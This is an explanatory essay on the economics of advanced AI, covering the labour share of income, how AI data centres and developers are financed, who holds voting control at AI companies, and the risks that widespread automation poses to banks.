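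A common reply appeals to Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. By this logic, people should always be able to specialise in what machines do relatively badly. Restrepo agrees that people would still find work, but disagrees that this would protect their share of income. If only people did some bottleneck work, output would eventually stop growing. For growth to continue, AI would have to do that work too, and the cost of using AI would then set the price of everything people sell.

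The labour share in this model cannot exceed H/(Q + H), which shrinks towards zero as computing power grows, though that might take a while. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, which makes at least 8 × 10^24 for eight billion people. He puts the total for all the world's computers at 10^21, based on an estimate from 2023. If computing power doubled every year from 2023, it would not reach even the lower human total until about 2036. The labour share could fall sooner if AI systems can do a job with fewer operations than a brain uses, but nobody yet knows whether they can for jobs in general.

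Restrepo also finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as much there as they did before AGI existed. If that were more than their current wages, the move would raise total output. But in his model, markets already maximise output, so total wages cannot have fallen. The argument fails if people and machines compete for something limited, such as land. It also covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose a lot. If progress depends on inventing new AI methods rather than building more computers, pay for some skills could drop suddenly, while people in the last jobs to be automated could earn a large premium until those jobs were automated too.

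### What has happened to the labour share so far

US workers received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In September, the Bureau had reported a lower share, 52.8%, for the second quarter, but it has since revised its data back to 2021, making 53.0% the record low. The share fell by 1.6% in a year, or nearly a percentage point, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5% since 2020, according to S&P Global (2026). These figures cover businesses outside farming, about three-quarters of the economy. They exclude government, where pay makes up most of measured output, which is one reason they are lower than the 60% that economists often quote for the whole economy.

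Most of the decline in labour's share of income came before generative AI. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) dates the start of the sustained fall to the early 2000s, and lists technological change, the growth of very large "superstar" firms and higher profit margins among the explanations economists have proposed. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) adds weaker unions and factories moving abroad. The New York Fed's economists found that the share had dropped another 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, almost entirely because it fell within industries rather than because activity moved between them. They found the same pattern in the two previous recessions. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), finds that the return on capital has been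 higher since the pandemic. That timing suggests that at least part of the change had causes other than AI.

Some of the latest fall in the labour share may not be a gain for owners. Joel Prakken argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that economists should subtract customs duties and similar taxes from output before calculating the share, because neither workers nor owners receive that money. If workers get 54 out of an output of 100 and the government then collects another 2 in duties, measured output rises to 102 and the labour share falls to 52.9%, although owners have gained nothing. After this correction, Prakken finds no decline between the release of ChatGPT and the first quarter of 2026. His series stops before the two most recent quarters, so there could still have been an effect in the middle of this year.

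Other economists also find little influence from AI. In *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon says the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom, though he sees no reason why labour's share couldn't fall below 50%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff judge AI's effects on jobs and productivity to be small so far.

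AI could lower the labour share even without replacing any workers. Krugman points out that data centres need enormous amounts of capital but few employees, and that investment in them is crowding out housing and factories, which would have employed more people, so he expects wages to grow more slowly. The argument is plausible, but building data centres and their equipment also creates jobs, and nobody has convincingly separated the two effects.

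Present figures are a poor guide to an economy with AGI. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that AI's effects on the labour market so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. The low labour share is evidence that income can move to owners over a few decades, but it isn't evidence that AI caused the shift.

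### Would people still be needed, or wanted?

The case for a near-zero labour share depends on machines being able to do every essential task. Suppose a product takes two tasks, and AI does one for almost nothing. If only people can do the other, they will receive nearly the whole price. Trammell and Patel accept this, and write that the labour share could even rise if people remained a bottleneck. Even very automated industries depend on people somewhere. Trammell has pointed out that when economists trace US computers and electronics back through their suppliers, about half of the value still goes to labour.

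A high wage also gives companies a reason to automate the job. If an industry worth billions depended on a few thousand specialists, a company that built a machine to replace them could collect a large part of those billions. So this objection holds as long as machines can't do some essential task, or the law reserves it for people. That could be a long time if robots remain clumsy, but the objection is about when full automation arrives.

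Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, and Alex Imas object that people will pay for some things because a human provides them, which could hold even under full automation. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and he includes much more in it than artists and athletes. A machine might do a doctor's paperwork and reach the diagnosis, while patients still pay extra to hear the result from a person. In an experiment by Imas and his colleagues, people bidding real money for an art print offered much more for a unique print by a human artist than for one by an AI. When the print was one of 500, bids for the human's work dropped sharply, while bids for the AI's didn't change. The premium therefore seems to come from a personal connection, which a nurse or a tutor can offer more easily than someone making identical goods.

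Imas and Restrepo disagree most clearly on this point. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether a parent would refuse a sick child better treatment because a machine provided it. Probably few would, but a parent might want a human nurse as well as the machine's treatment.

How much this would help workers depends on what fraction of all spending goes to human services. If everyone spent all their income and 30% of it went to human services, the labour share would be 30%. If owners instead put half of their income into more machines and 30% of the remaining spending went to human services, the labour share would be about 18%. Trammell expects the fraction to shrink. He says a medieval Mongolian imagining great wealth might have expected people to soon have enough yurts and horses and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people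 invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Imas acknowledges that economists lack the data on demand that would settle this, and one experiment with art prints is weak evidence.

### Gains for consumers and landowners

Competition might also stop the companies that develop AI from keeping the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century, and consumers got most of the rest. Trammell and Patel make the same point about railways, which mostly benefited the people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried.

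Cheaper goods would raise living standards a lot, but they wouldn't restore labour's share of income. If prices fell by 90%, a pensioner with $20,000 a year could buy ten times as much, but someone who had lost their wage and had no other income could still buy nothing. Competition wouldn't restore labour's share either, because it removes only profits above the normal return on capital. In Restrepo's model, every market is competitive, yet almost all income goes to the owners of computing power.

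However, if anyone can build more chips and robots, competition lowers what each machine earns, and income might shift from the owners of machines to the owners of things nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals and good sites for power stations. Owners of natural resources currently receive about 5% of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel think that share could stay low for a long time. They expect it to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories fill the available space.

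Workers would be worse off if electricity and land were the scarce inputs than if chips were. Restrepo's finding that total wages would rise no longer holds if data centres can outbid households for electricity and land, because the same pay would buy less heating and a smaller home. The bidding would benefit the owners of land and energy, who include farmers, oil states and pension funds as well as rich families.

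## Who finances AI and who controls it

Rich families and banks could try to own AI-driven production by paying for it now, while the companies building it need money. The economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) points out in *Financing the AI Buildout* that AI is an infrastructure project as well as a software business. The money goes into data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips, and into the electricity, cooling and network equipment they need. The largest data centres belong to the hyperscalers, a few companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's owner). AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rent most of their computing power.

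For years the hyperscalers could pay for data centres out of their profits from advertising, online shopping and cloud services, but that has become harder. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, America's largest technology firms invested more than they earned from operations for the first time. A company that does this has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

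### Where the money comes from

A later version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, which he presented at the Brookings Institution in September, estimates AI infrastructure investment at $10.3 trillion through 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, as Brown (2026) reports in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*. He says this is 50% larger than the railway boom, the next largest in American history. The paper also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the big technology companies will need about $2.9 trillion through 2028, more than half of it from outside investors. More than half of the outside money would be debt, and about $700 billion would come from private credit, according to reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*, a Greek article on the Bank of England's July report.

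Bonds are the simplest kind of outside money. The hyperscalers are on course to issue more than $305 billion of them in 2026, according to the Bank of England's November report, as described in Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* adds that this is more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Insurers, pension funds and asset managers buy most such bonds, largely with other people's savings.

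JPMorgan counts a wider group of AI-focused companies and puts their highly rated bonds at $368 billion this year and $450 billion in 2027, according to Bloomberg (2026). For 2027 it also expects $65 billion of borrowing by companies with weaker credit, and $25–35 billion of securitised debt, in which a bank or fund bundles many payments, such as rents from data centres, and sells shares of the bundle. JPMorgan arranges and makes such loans, so it would earn more fees if borrowing grew as it forecasts. But it also expects AI investment to level off in 2028, after nearly doubling to $1.4 trillion in 2027. It thinks the debt markets are approaching the limit of what they can absorb, so hyperscalers and other shareholders will have to put in $2.9 trillion of their own money over five years.

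Some borrowing doesn't appear among a hyperscaler's debts. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, a $30 billion project, belongs to a separate company. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of that company and Meta owns 20%. The company raised most of the money by selling bonds, and Meta rents the data centre on a lease that it can leave after four years. Meta has promised to cover part of the loss if it leaves and the site has lost too much value. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the interest rate on the bonds is at least a percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own, which adds more than $5 billion to the cost over the life of the deal.

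Meta is paying for flexibility. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in his lecture slides, *Data Centers*, that these arrangements increase borrowing and make risks harder to see while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings. The BIS, which serves the world's central banks, uses the term "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. Banks take part less visibly, by providing credit lines to the vehicles that hold the data centres. According to World Journal, the Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. Many of those commitments are future rents and purchases, so the figure is not comparable with the $305 billion of bonds.

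Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, more often buy shares than lend. In October 2025 a group that included BlackRock and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, agreed to buy the data centre operator Aligned for about $40 billion. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, was one of the two lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. These state-backed investors act for governments, and no family can inherit GIC.

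Suppliers are another large source of money. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of the developer. If the developer later fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer. The Bank of England warned about such circular deals in July, because one disappointment could make investors lower their expectations for many companies at once.

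Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that within six years the infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year, about 9% of GDP, to earn a 10% return on this investment. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and OpenAI has told investors that it is earning at a rate of $50 billion a year. Together that is about 3% of the required $3.7 trillion. Hyperscalers also sell AI services to many other customers, so the real gap is smaller but still enormous.

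### What a lender gets

Suppose the owners of a $10 billion data centre pay $2 billion themselves and borrow the other $8 billion. The table shows how the centre's value is divided between them and their lenders if that value changes before they have repaid any of the loan.

| Value of the data centre | Lenders' part | Owners' part |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $8 billion | $22 billion |
| $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
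| $8 billion | $8 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | nothing |

If the centre becomes worth $30 billion, the owners have eleven times what they put in. The lenders receive interest, $560 million a year at 7%, but they would receive the same amount if the centre only held its value. If its value falls to $5 billion and the owners stop paying, the lenders can take the centre but lose $3 billion. In general, if the centre is worth V and the debt is D, the lenders get the smaller of V and D, and the owners get whatever remains.

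Lenders therefore become owners of the data centre when it is worth least. Their loan equals 80% of the centre's value when it opens, but only 27% if that value rises to $30 billion. A bank that lent to every data centre in the world would be repaid in full if AI transformed the economy, but it would own almost none of the resulting wealth.

An important exception is the convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, usually at a price set in advance. If an investor lends a company $1 billion with the right to convert the loan into 1% of its shares, and the company becomes worth $1 trillion, those shares are worth $10 billion. Amazon made much of its early investment in Anthropic through convertible notes. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion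 for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of an accounting charge on its convertible notes rather than spending. Lenders can share in AI's success if they negotiate for it early enough, but the shares they receive may have few votes or none.

### Chips as collateral

Collateral is property that a lender may seize if the borrower doesn't pay. Land and power connections make good collateral because they stay useful for decades. Chips are worse because they lose value when better ones come out, even if they still work perfectly well. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to power, cool and house, so its owner makes $1.50. Then a new chip comes out that does twice as much work for the same $2. Customers will now pay at most $1 an hour for the old chip. It still costs 50 cents an hour to run, so its owner makes at most 50 cents, two-thirds less than before.

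A lender can protect itself by demanding quick repayment. Suppose a company borrows $8 billion to help buy $10 billion of chips and repays $1.6 billion a year for five years. If the chips lose 30% of their remaining value each year, they are worth $4.9 billion after two years, just enough to cover the $4.8 billion the company still owes. If they lose 40% a year, they are worth only $3.6 billion after two years, and the lender would lose $1.2 billion if the company went bankrupt then.

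This risk will matter more as the buildings fill with chips. JPMorgan expects that by 2031 AI chips could need four times as much financing as the powered buildings that house them. Columbia Business School describes firms exploring ways to lease chips and securitise the payments, as airlines and banks already do with aircraft. But an aircraft can fly for 25 years, whereas chips may be replaced much sooner because a new model is twice as fast.

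In his November 2025 paper *Bubble or Nothing*, Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a US think tank, argued that the AI industry's collateral was losing value and that its income did not cover its debts. He has since become less worried about the number of loans falling due at the same time, according to the property investors' association PREA (2026).

A shortage of computing power is supporting the value of older chips for now. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power it needed at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, according to *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German site finanzen.net. A lender that seized a data centre today could probably find a tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the shortage to end as property booms usually do, with too much building and a collapse in prices. Many borrowers would then default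 at the same time, and their lenders would all try to sell chips that few buyers wanted.

### Who has the votes

Providing money doesn't necessarily bring control, because companies can sell shares with few or no votes. Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the ten-vote shares, so they have slightly more than half of all votes while owning roughly an eighth of the company. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but has about 61% of the votes, so the other shareholders couldn't vote him out even if they all agreed.

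Amazon and Microsoft give every share one vote, and no founder holds a majority of the votes at either company. BlackRock and Vanguard are among the largest voting shareholders at both, so financial institutions have much more potential influence over these two hyperscalers than over the other two, even if they seldom use it.

Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in June 2026. According to investingLive (2026), Musk held 12.3% of the ordinary shares and 93.6% of the shares that carry ten votes each, which gave him 85.1% of all votes. These percentages imply that he owned roughly half of all shares. The offering barely changed his holdings, because SpaceX raised about $86 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, so new investors bought less than 5% of the company.

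SpaceX's amended prospectus (*S-1/A*) states that Musk's shares with ten votes each let him elect a majority of the board, and that his majority of all votes lets him elect the rest. Pension fund overseers objected in a letter that he can be dismissed only if he votes for his own removal, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX went ahead even though the overseers represent some of the largest pools of savings in America.

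Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion if one counts shares it has promised but not yet issued, and raised $107.3 billion. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out the structure in its revised prospectus:

- The seven founders share control of a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't decide alone.
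- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have five independent trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.
- Ordinary investors' shares carry one vote each, but all of them together have only 49.9% of the votes.
- Business partners mostly hold shares without general voting rights.

The Trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to choose the other three. Outside investors therefore cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes, even though the founders own about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. When Anthropic listed, technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent agreed to invest another $26 billion in non-voting shares.

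Neither the founders' special share nor the Trust's pays a dividend, so Anthropic separates control rights from cash-flow rights unusually cleanly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can choose directors who might. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. An early copy of the prospectus warned investors that some decisions could conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

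OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, and it has filed papers with the US regulator confidentially, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?* (2026), so there is no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business because it alone can appoint and remove the directors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Staff can limit the Foundation's control in practice. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and had to take him back within days after almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

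At each of these three developers, formal power belongs to a founder, a group of founders or a nonprofit, not to a bank or a family with old wealth. Savers and pension funds own a large part of the industry, since AI-related companies now make up about half the value of the S&P 500, up from about a quarter in 2022. They will receive much of the income if AI succeeds, but they have much less influence over what the companies do.

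### AI's leaders, Ford and Rockefeller

The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* compares today's AI leaders with past tycoons. It covers eleven waves of technology in America over 150 years, from railways to the internet, and picks the five people who did most to control or popularise each. It ranks them by their companies' revenue, employment and market value at their peak, together with their personal wealth and control of the company. To make periods comparable, it measures these against benchmarks such as GDP or population at the time.

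Henry Ford ranks first. John D. Rockefeller was richer, with a fortune of around 1.5% of American GDP, but Ford employed about 0.15% of the population in 1925, and his family owned the whole company after he bought out the other shareholders in 1919. Among living people, Jeff Bezos of Amazon is fourth, Musk eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh, all mainly because of their non-AI businesses. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI research, rank in the bottom half.

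The ranking is useful evidence that some earlier tycoons had more power than AI's leaders have now. The Economist calls it a best estimate, since data on early fortunes are poor and the score for corporate control is subjective. But it also counts employees as a source of power, which makes less sense for AI. Ford needed tens of thousands of workers to make his cars, and they could strike. An AI company that did the same amount of business with a few thousand staff would score lower on employment, although its boss might have fewer people to persuade. The Economist also cites Amodei's small stake in Anthropic as a sign of weakness. He does have much less control than Ford did, but mostly because he shares it with six other founders.

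Henry Ford distrusted bankers, and profits from the Model T allowed him to avoid depending on them. The most powerful banker in the article is J. Pierpont Morgan, who "personally functioned as America's central bank" during the crisis of 1907. He had the most influence over other people's companies when those companies were short of money.

### Financiers' leverage in a downturn

The best argument that financiers could still gain control is that AI companies are now extraordinarily short of money. Investors have already forced OpenAI to change its plans. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. After investors were less interested than it expected, it lowered the target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*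 (2026).

So far, though, investors have bargained over price, not control. Prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares cut their valuation from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.5 trillion or less, but they accepted the founders' 50.1%. AI companies depend on their investors, but an investor with a large stake also depends on the company and can't easily threaten to pull out. The Japanese investment company SoftBank expected to have about $65 billion in OpenAI by October 2026, and its own shares fell by 13% in a day on reports that OpenAI would delay its listing, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026).

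A company about to run out of cash has much less choice, as SoftBank's rescue of the office rental company WeWork showed in 2019. Adam Neumann, a founder of WeWork, held shares with many votes each and seemed impossible to remove. When WeWork tried to go public, investors balked at its losses and his control, and the listing collapsed. Neumann's shares still protected him from being voted out, but WeWork had only weeks of cash left and only SoftBank would provide more. As part of the rescue, he gave up his majority of the votes and his board seat in return for a very large payment.

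Railways are an industry-wide precedent. After the panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt. Morgan's bank reorganised several of the largest. Bondholders accepted lower interest, shareholders put in more cash, and the shares went into voting trusts, in which a few trustees, often Morgan and his allies, cast all the votes for years. Railways kept carrying America's freight for decades, so financiers who gained control during the slump still had it when profits recovered.

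The railway case shows how lenders could still own data centres once AI does most of the work. Lenders seize data centres when AI disappoints, but AI could disappoint investors in 2028 and still replace most labour in the 2040s. In the example of the $10 billion data centre, lenders who took it over when it was worth $5 billion and kept it until it was worth $30 billion would end up with far more than the $8 billion they had lent.

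How much lenders could gain depends on what they seized. The lenders to Hyperion have a claim on a building that Meta rents, but no votes at Meta. If Meta stopped paying, they would get the building and a claim for compensation, but not the AI models, the engineers or the customers. The hyperscalers also have other profitable businesses, so they could probably survive an AI slump by building less.

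Developers are more exposed because they have much less other income. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its current annual revenue. It isn't in immediate danger, because it had $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and $70 billion of the commitments falls due within a year. If its revenue stopped growing, however, it would have to renegotiate or raise more money. Many of the companies it would negotiate with are its suppliers, including SpaceX, from which it rents computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). A crisis at Anthropic might therefore give more power to a rival technology company than to any bank.

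American banks also face a legal obstacle that Morgan did not. Since the twentieth century, US law has largely kept banks from owning ordinary businesses, and a bank that seizes a company or a building for an unpaid debt normally has to sell it within a few years. Private credit funds, sovereign wealth funds, rich families and the hyperscalers are freer to buy assets cheaply and hold them. Those that had lent little to AI before a slump and still had cash would be the most likely to profit from it. Many banks would be dealing with losses on their other assets.

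## What would happen to the banks themselves

Most of a bank's assets are loans and bonds, and AI that replaced labour could reduce the value of both. Borrowers who lost their wages might stop repaying, and if interest rates rose, investors would pay less for the bank's old bonds. AI could also force the bank to pay its depositors more. Shareholders absorb such losses first, and in the earlier example, a loss of 8% was enough to wipe them out.

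### Loans that people repay from their wages

American households owed $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Household Debt Increased Moderately; Delinquency Transition Rates Remain Flat*. Mortgages made up $13.4 trillion of this, car loans $1.73 trillion, student loans $1.66 trillion and credit cards $1.29 trillion. Most borrowers depend on their wages to repay.

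Suppose a couple buys a $400,000 house with a $320,000 mortgage, and then both lose their jobs. They use up their savings and stop paying, so the bank sells the house. At the original price, the bank would get all its money back. But if many of their neighbours have also lost their jobs, more houses are for sale and fewer people can get a mortgage. If the price falls by 30% and the sale costs a tenth of the proceeds, the bank receives $252,000 and loses $68,000, about a fifth of the loan.

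If half of the bank's assets are mortgages like this one, and one borrower in ten defaults, the bank loses about 1% of its assets. If the bank has capital worth 8% of its assets, three-quarters of the borrowers would have to default to use it up. If house prices fell by 50% instead, defaults by a little over a third of them would use it up. By comparison, about 9% of US mortgage debt was at least 90 days late at the worst point after the 2008 crisis. Credit card lenders are less protected, because they have no house to sell.

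American banks have also passed much of the risk to the government. Government-backed companies and agencies guarantee roughly two-thirds of mortgage debt, and the federal government made most student loans itself. If millions of people lost their wages, taxpayers would bear many of the losses before any bank did.

So far, borrowers show little sign of this kind of distress. About 5.0% of household debt was overdue in the third quarter, up from 4.7% in the second. *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) describes this as in line with levels before the pandemic and well below those in the financial crisis. Bloomberg's *US Household Delinquencies Rise Slightly, NY Fed Report Shows* reports that 1.13% of mortgage debt is more than 90 days late, the highest share since early 2018 but still very low.

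Lenders have also been choosier than they were before 2008. Most recent mortgages went to people with credit scores above 760, and few to people below 660 (McBride, 2026, *Q3 NY Fed Report*). This protects banks well in an ordinary recession, but it may not help much if AI replaces their borrowers' jobs. A credit score records how reliably someone paid their debts while they had an income. A software developer with a score of 800 can still lose her job, and language models can already do many of the tasks in well-paid office work.

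The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests each year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. In its 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 33%. The 22 banks tested would have lost about $550 billion in total, but all would have kept more capital than the required minimum. Amodei thought 20% unemployment was possible, which is twice the rate in the test, and full automation would raise it much further. The test also assumed that interest rates would fall, as they usually do in a recession, and falling rates make banks' bonds more valuable. AI could bring high unemployment and high interest rates at the same time.

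### Why faster growth could raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If everyone expects this, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the few remaining savers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill them, because they would see no point in saving. In the simplest version of their argument,

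r = ρ + g/θ

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth of consumption, ρ measures how impatient people are, and θ measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which is how Chow and colleagues define a transformative AI that does what people want, gives 31%.

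They find some support in past data from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth. They admit that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. They also describe two cases in which expected growth would not raise rates. People might care only about how much they have relative to others, or AI might invent so many new things to buy that an extra dollar stayed as valuable to a rich person.

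The economist Caleb Maresca has modelled both a rise and a fall in interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households save partly because wealth would have strategic value once AI arrived, and interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough. But in a newer paper, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. A fall is plausible if many people expect to lose their wages even as the economy grows, because they would want to save more and keep their savings somewhere safe. Banks' old bonds would then hold their value, although banks earn less from deposits when rates are close to zero. The direction of interest rates after AGI is therefore uncertain, and banks' bonds are in danger only if rates rise, as Chow and colleagues expect.

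### What higher rates do to old bonds

Old bonds lose value when interest rates rise, as they did in Britain in 2022. Suppose a bank has paid $100 for a ten-year bond that pays $4 a year. Its price is what the remaining payments are worth at the new interest rate, y:

price = 4/(1 + y) + 4/(1 + y)² + … + 104/(1 + y)¹⁰

At 8%, this comes to about $73. The table shows the price at several rates and the loss for a bank with 35% of its assets in such bonds.

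| New interest rate | Price of the old bond | Loss as a share of the bank's assets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $92 | 2.7% |
| 6% | $85 | 5.2% |
| 7% | $79 | 7.4% |
| 8% | $73 | 9.4% |

At an interest rate of 31%, as in Chow and colleagues' extreme case, and with no inflation, the bond would be worth about $19. Fixed-rate mortgages lose value in the same way. A bank with capital worth 8% of its assets would survive an interest rate of 7% but fail at 8%, even if every borrower repaid in full.

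Silicon Valley Bank failed for this reason in March 2023. Its customers were mostly technology companies, which had deposited large sums during the boom of 2020 and 2021, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds at low rates. By the end of 2022, higher interest rates had taken about $15 billion off the value of the bonds it planned to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its capital of about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed it to leave these losses out of its capital as long as it didn't sell. But customers were withdrawing money, and on 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the day after. More than 90% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave quickly.

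Interest rates rose sharply again in the third quarter of 2026. The yield on ten-year US government bonds went from 4.44% to 5.29%, and American banks' paper losses on their securities reached $486 billion, according to Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses*. In March the losses were $325.1 billion, according to the *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026) from the FDIC, the federal agency that insures deposits. The current losses are still well below the $684 billion of late 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026), and they amount to about 2% of banks' assets. Most banks could absorb that, but some are weaker than the average.

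It is unclear how much of the rise in rates is due to AI. The bank ING estimates that AI accounts for about a fifth of it, with about 70% of that share coming from hopes of faster growth and 25% from borrowing by AI companies, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, found a small effect in a study of only 14 bond sales by large technology companies. The ten-year government rate rose by 0.038 percentage points more on days when companies announced these sales than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026).

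Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, thinks government deficits are the main cause. He points out that AI shares fell in early November while long-term rates hardly moved. But in an earlier sell-off the ten-year rate dropped by 0.17 percentage points in a week, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). Two short episodes aren't enough evidence to establish the main cause.

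In any case, investors are not expecting explosive growth. *Can Wall Street keep partying while bond markets burn?* (2026) puts the ten-year real rate at nearly 3%. With the same values for ρ and θ, Chow and colleagues' formula translates that rate into growth of 2% a year, which is ordinary.

### Competition for deposits and loans

A bank can avoid selling a bond at a loss by keeping it for ten years and collecting the full $100. But it has to fund the bond in the meantime. If its depositors accept 1% interest, the bank earns $3 a year on a bond that pays $4. If they demand 8%, it loses $4 a year for ten years. Discounted at 8%, those losses are worth about $27 today, which equals the bond's fall in price.

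Banks rely on customers who don't move their money. Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl showed in *Banking on Deposits* (2021) that the interest banks pay on deposits rises much less than market rates do, which protects banks from losses on long-term assets. Many people leave thousands of dollars in an account that pays almost nothing because switching is a nuisance. An AI agent with permission to move their money could compare banks' rates every day and switch accounts for them.

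Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $60 in accounts that pay 1%, while its competitors offer 4%. If agents forced it to match that rate, it would pay an extra $1.80 a year. In the third quarter, American banks earned profits at an annual rate of about $1.28 per $100 of assets, so an average bank in this position would lose money unless it could charge borrowers more. Agents would mostly move deposits from one bank to another, so total deposits might barely change, but banks would have to pay more for them and each bank could lose them faster.

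Earlier technology has had a milder effect of this kind. Koont, Santos and Zingales found in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"* (2023) that when interest rates rise, deposits leave banks with good digital services faster than they leave other banks. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in its 2025 review of global banking that AI agents could cut banks' global profits by $170 billion, or 9%, if banks didn't adapt. McKinsey sells advice on how to adapt, so its forecast deserves some caution.

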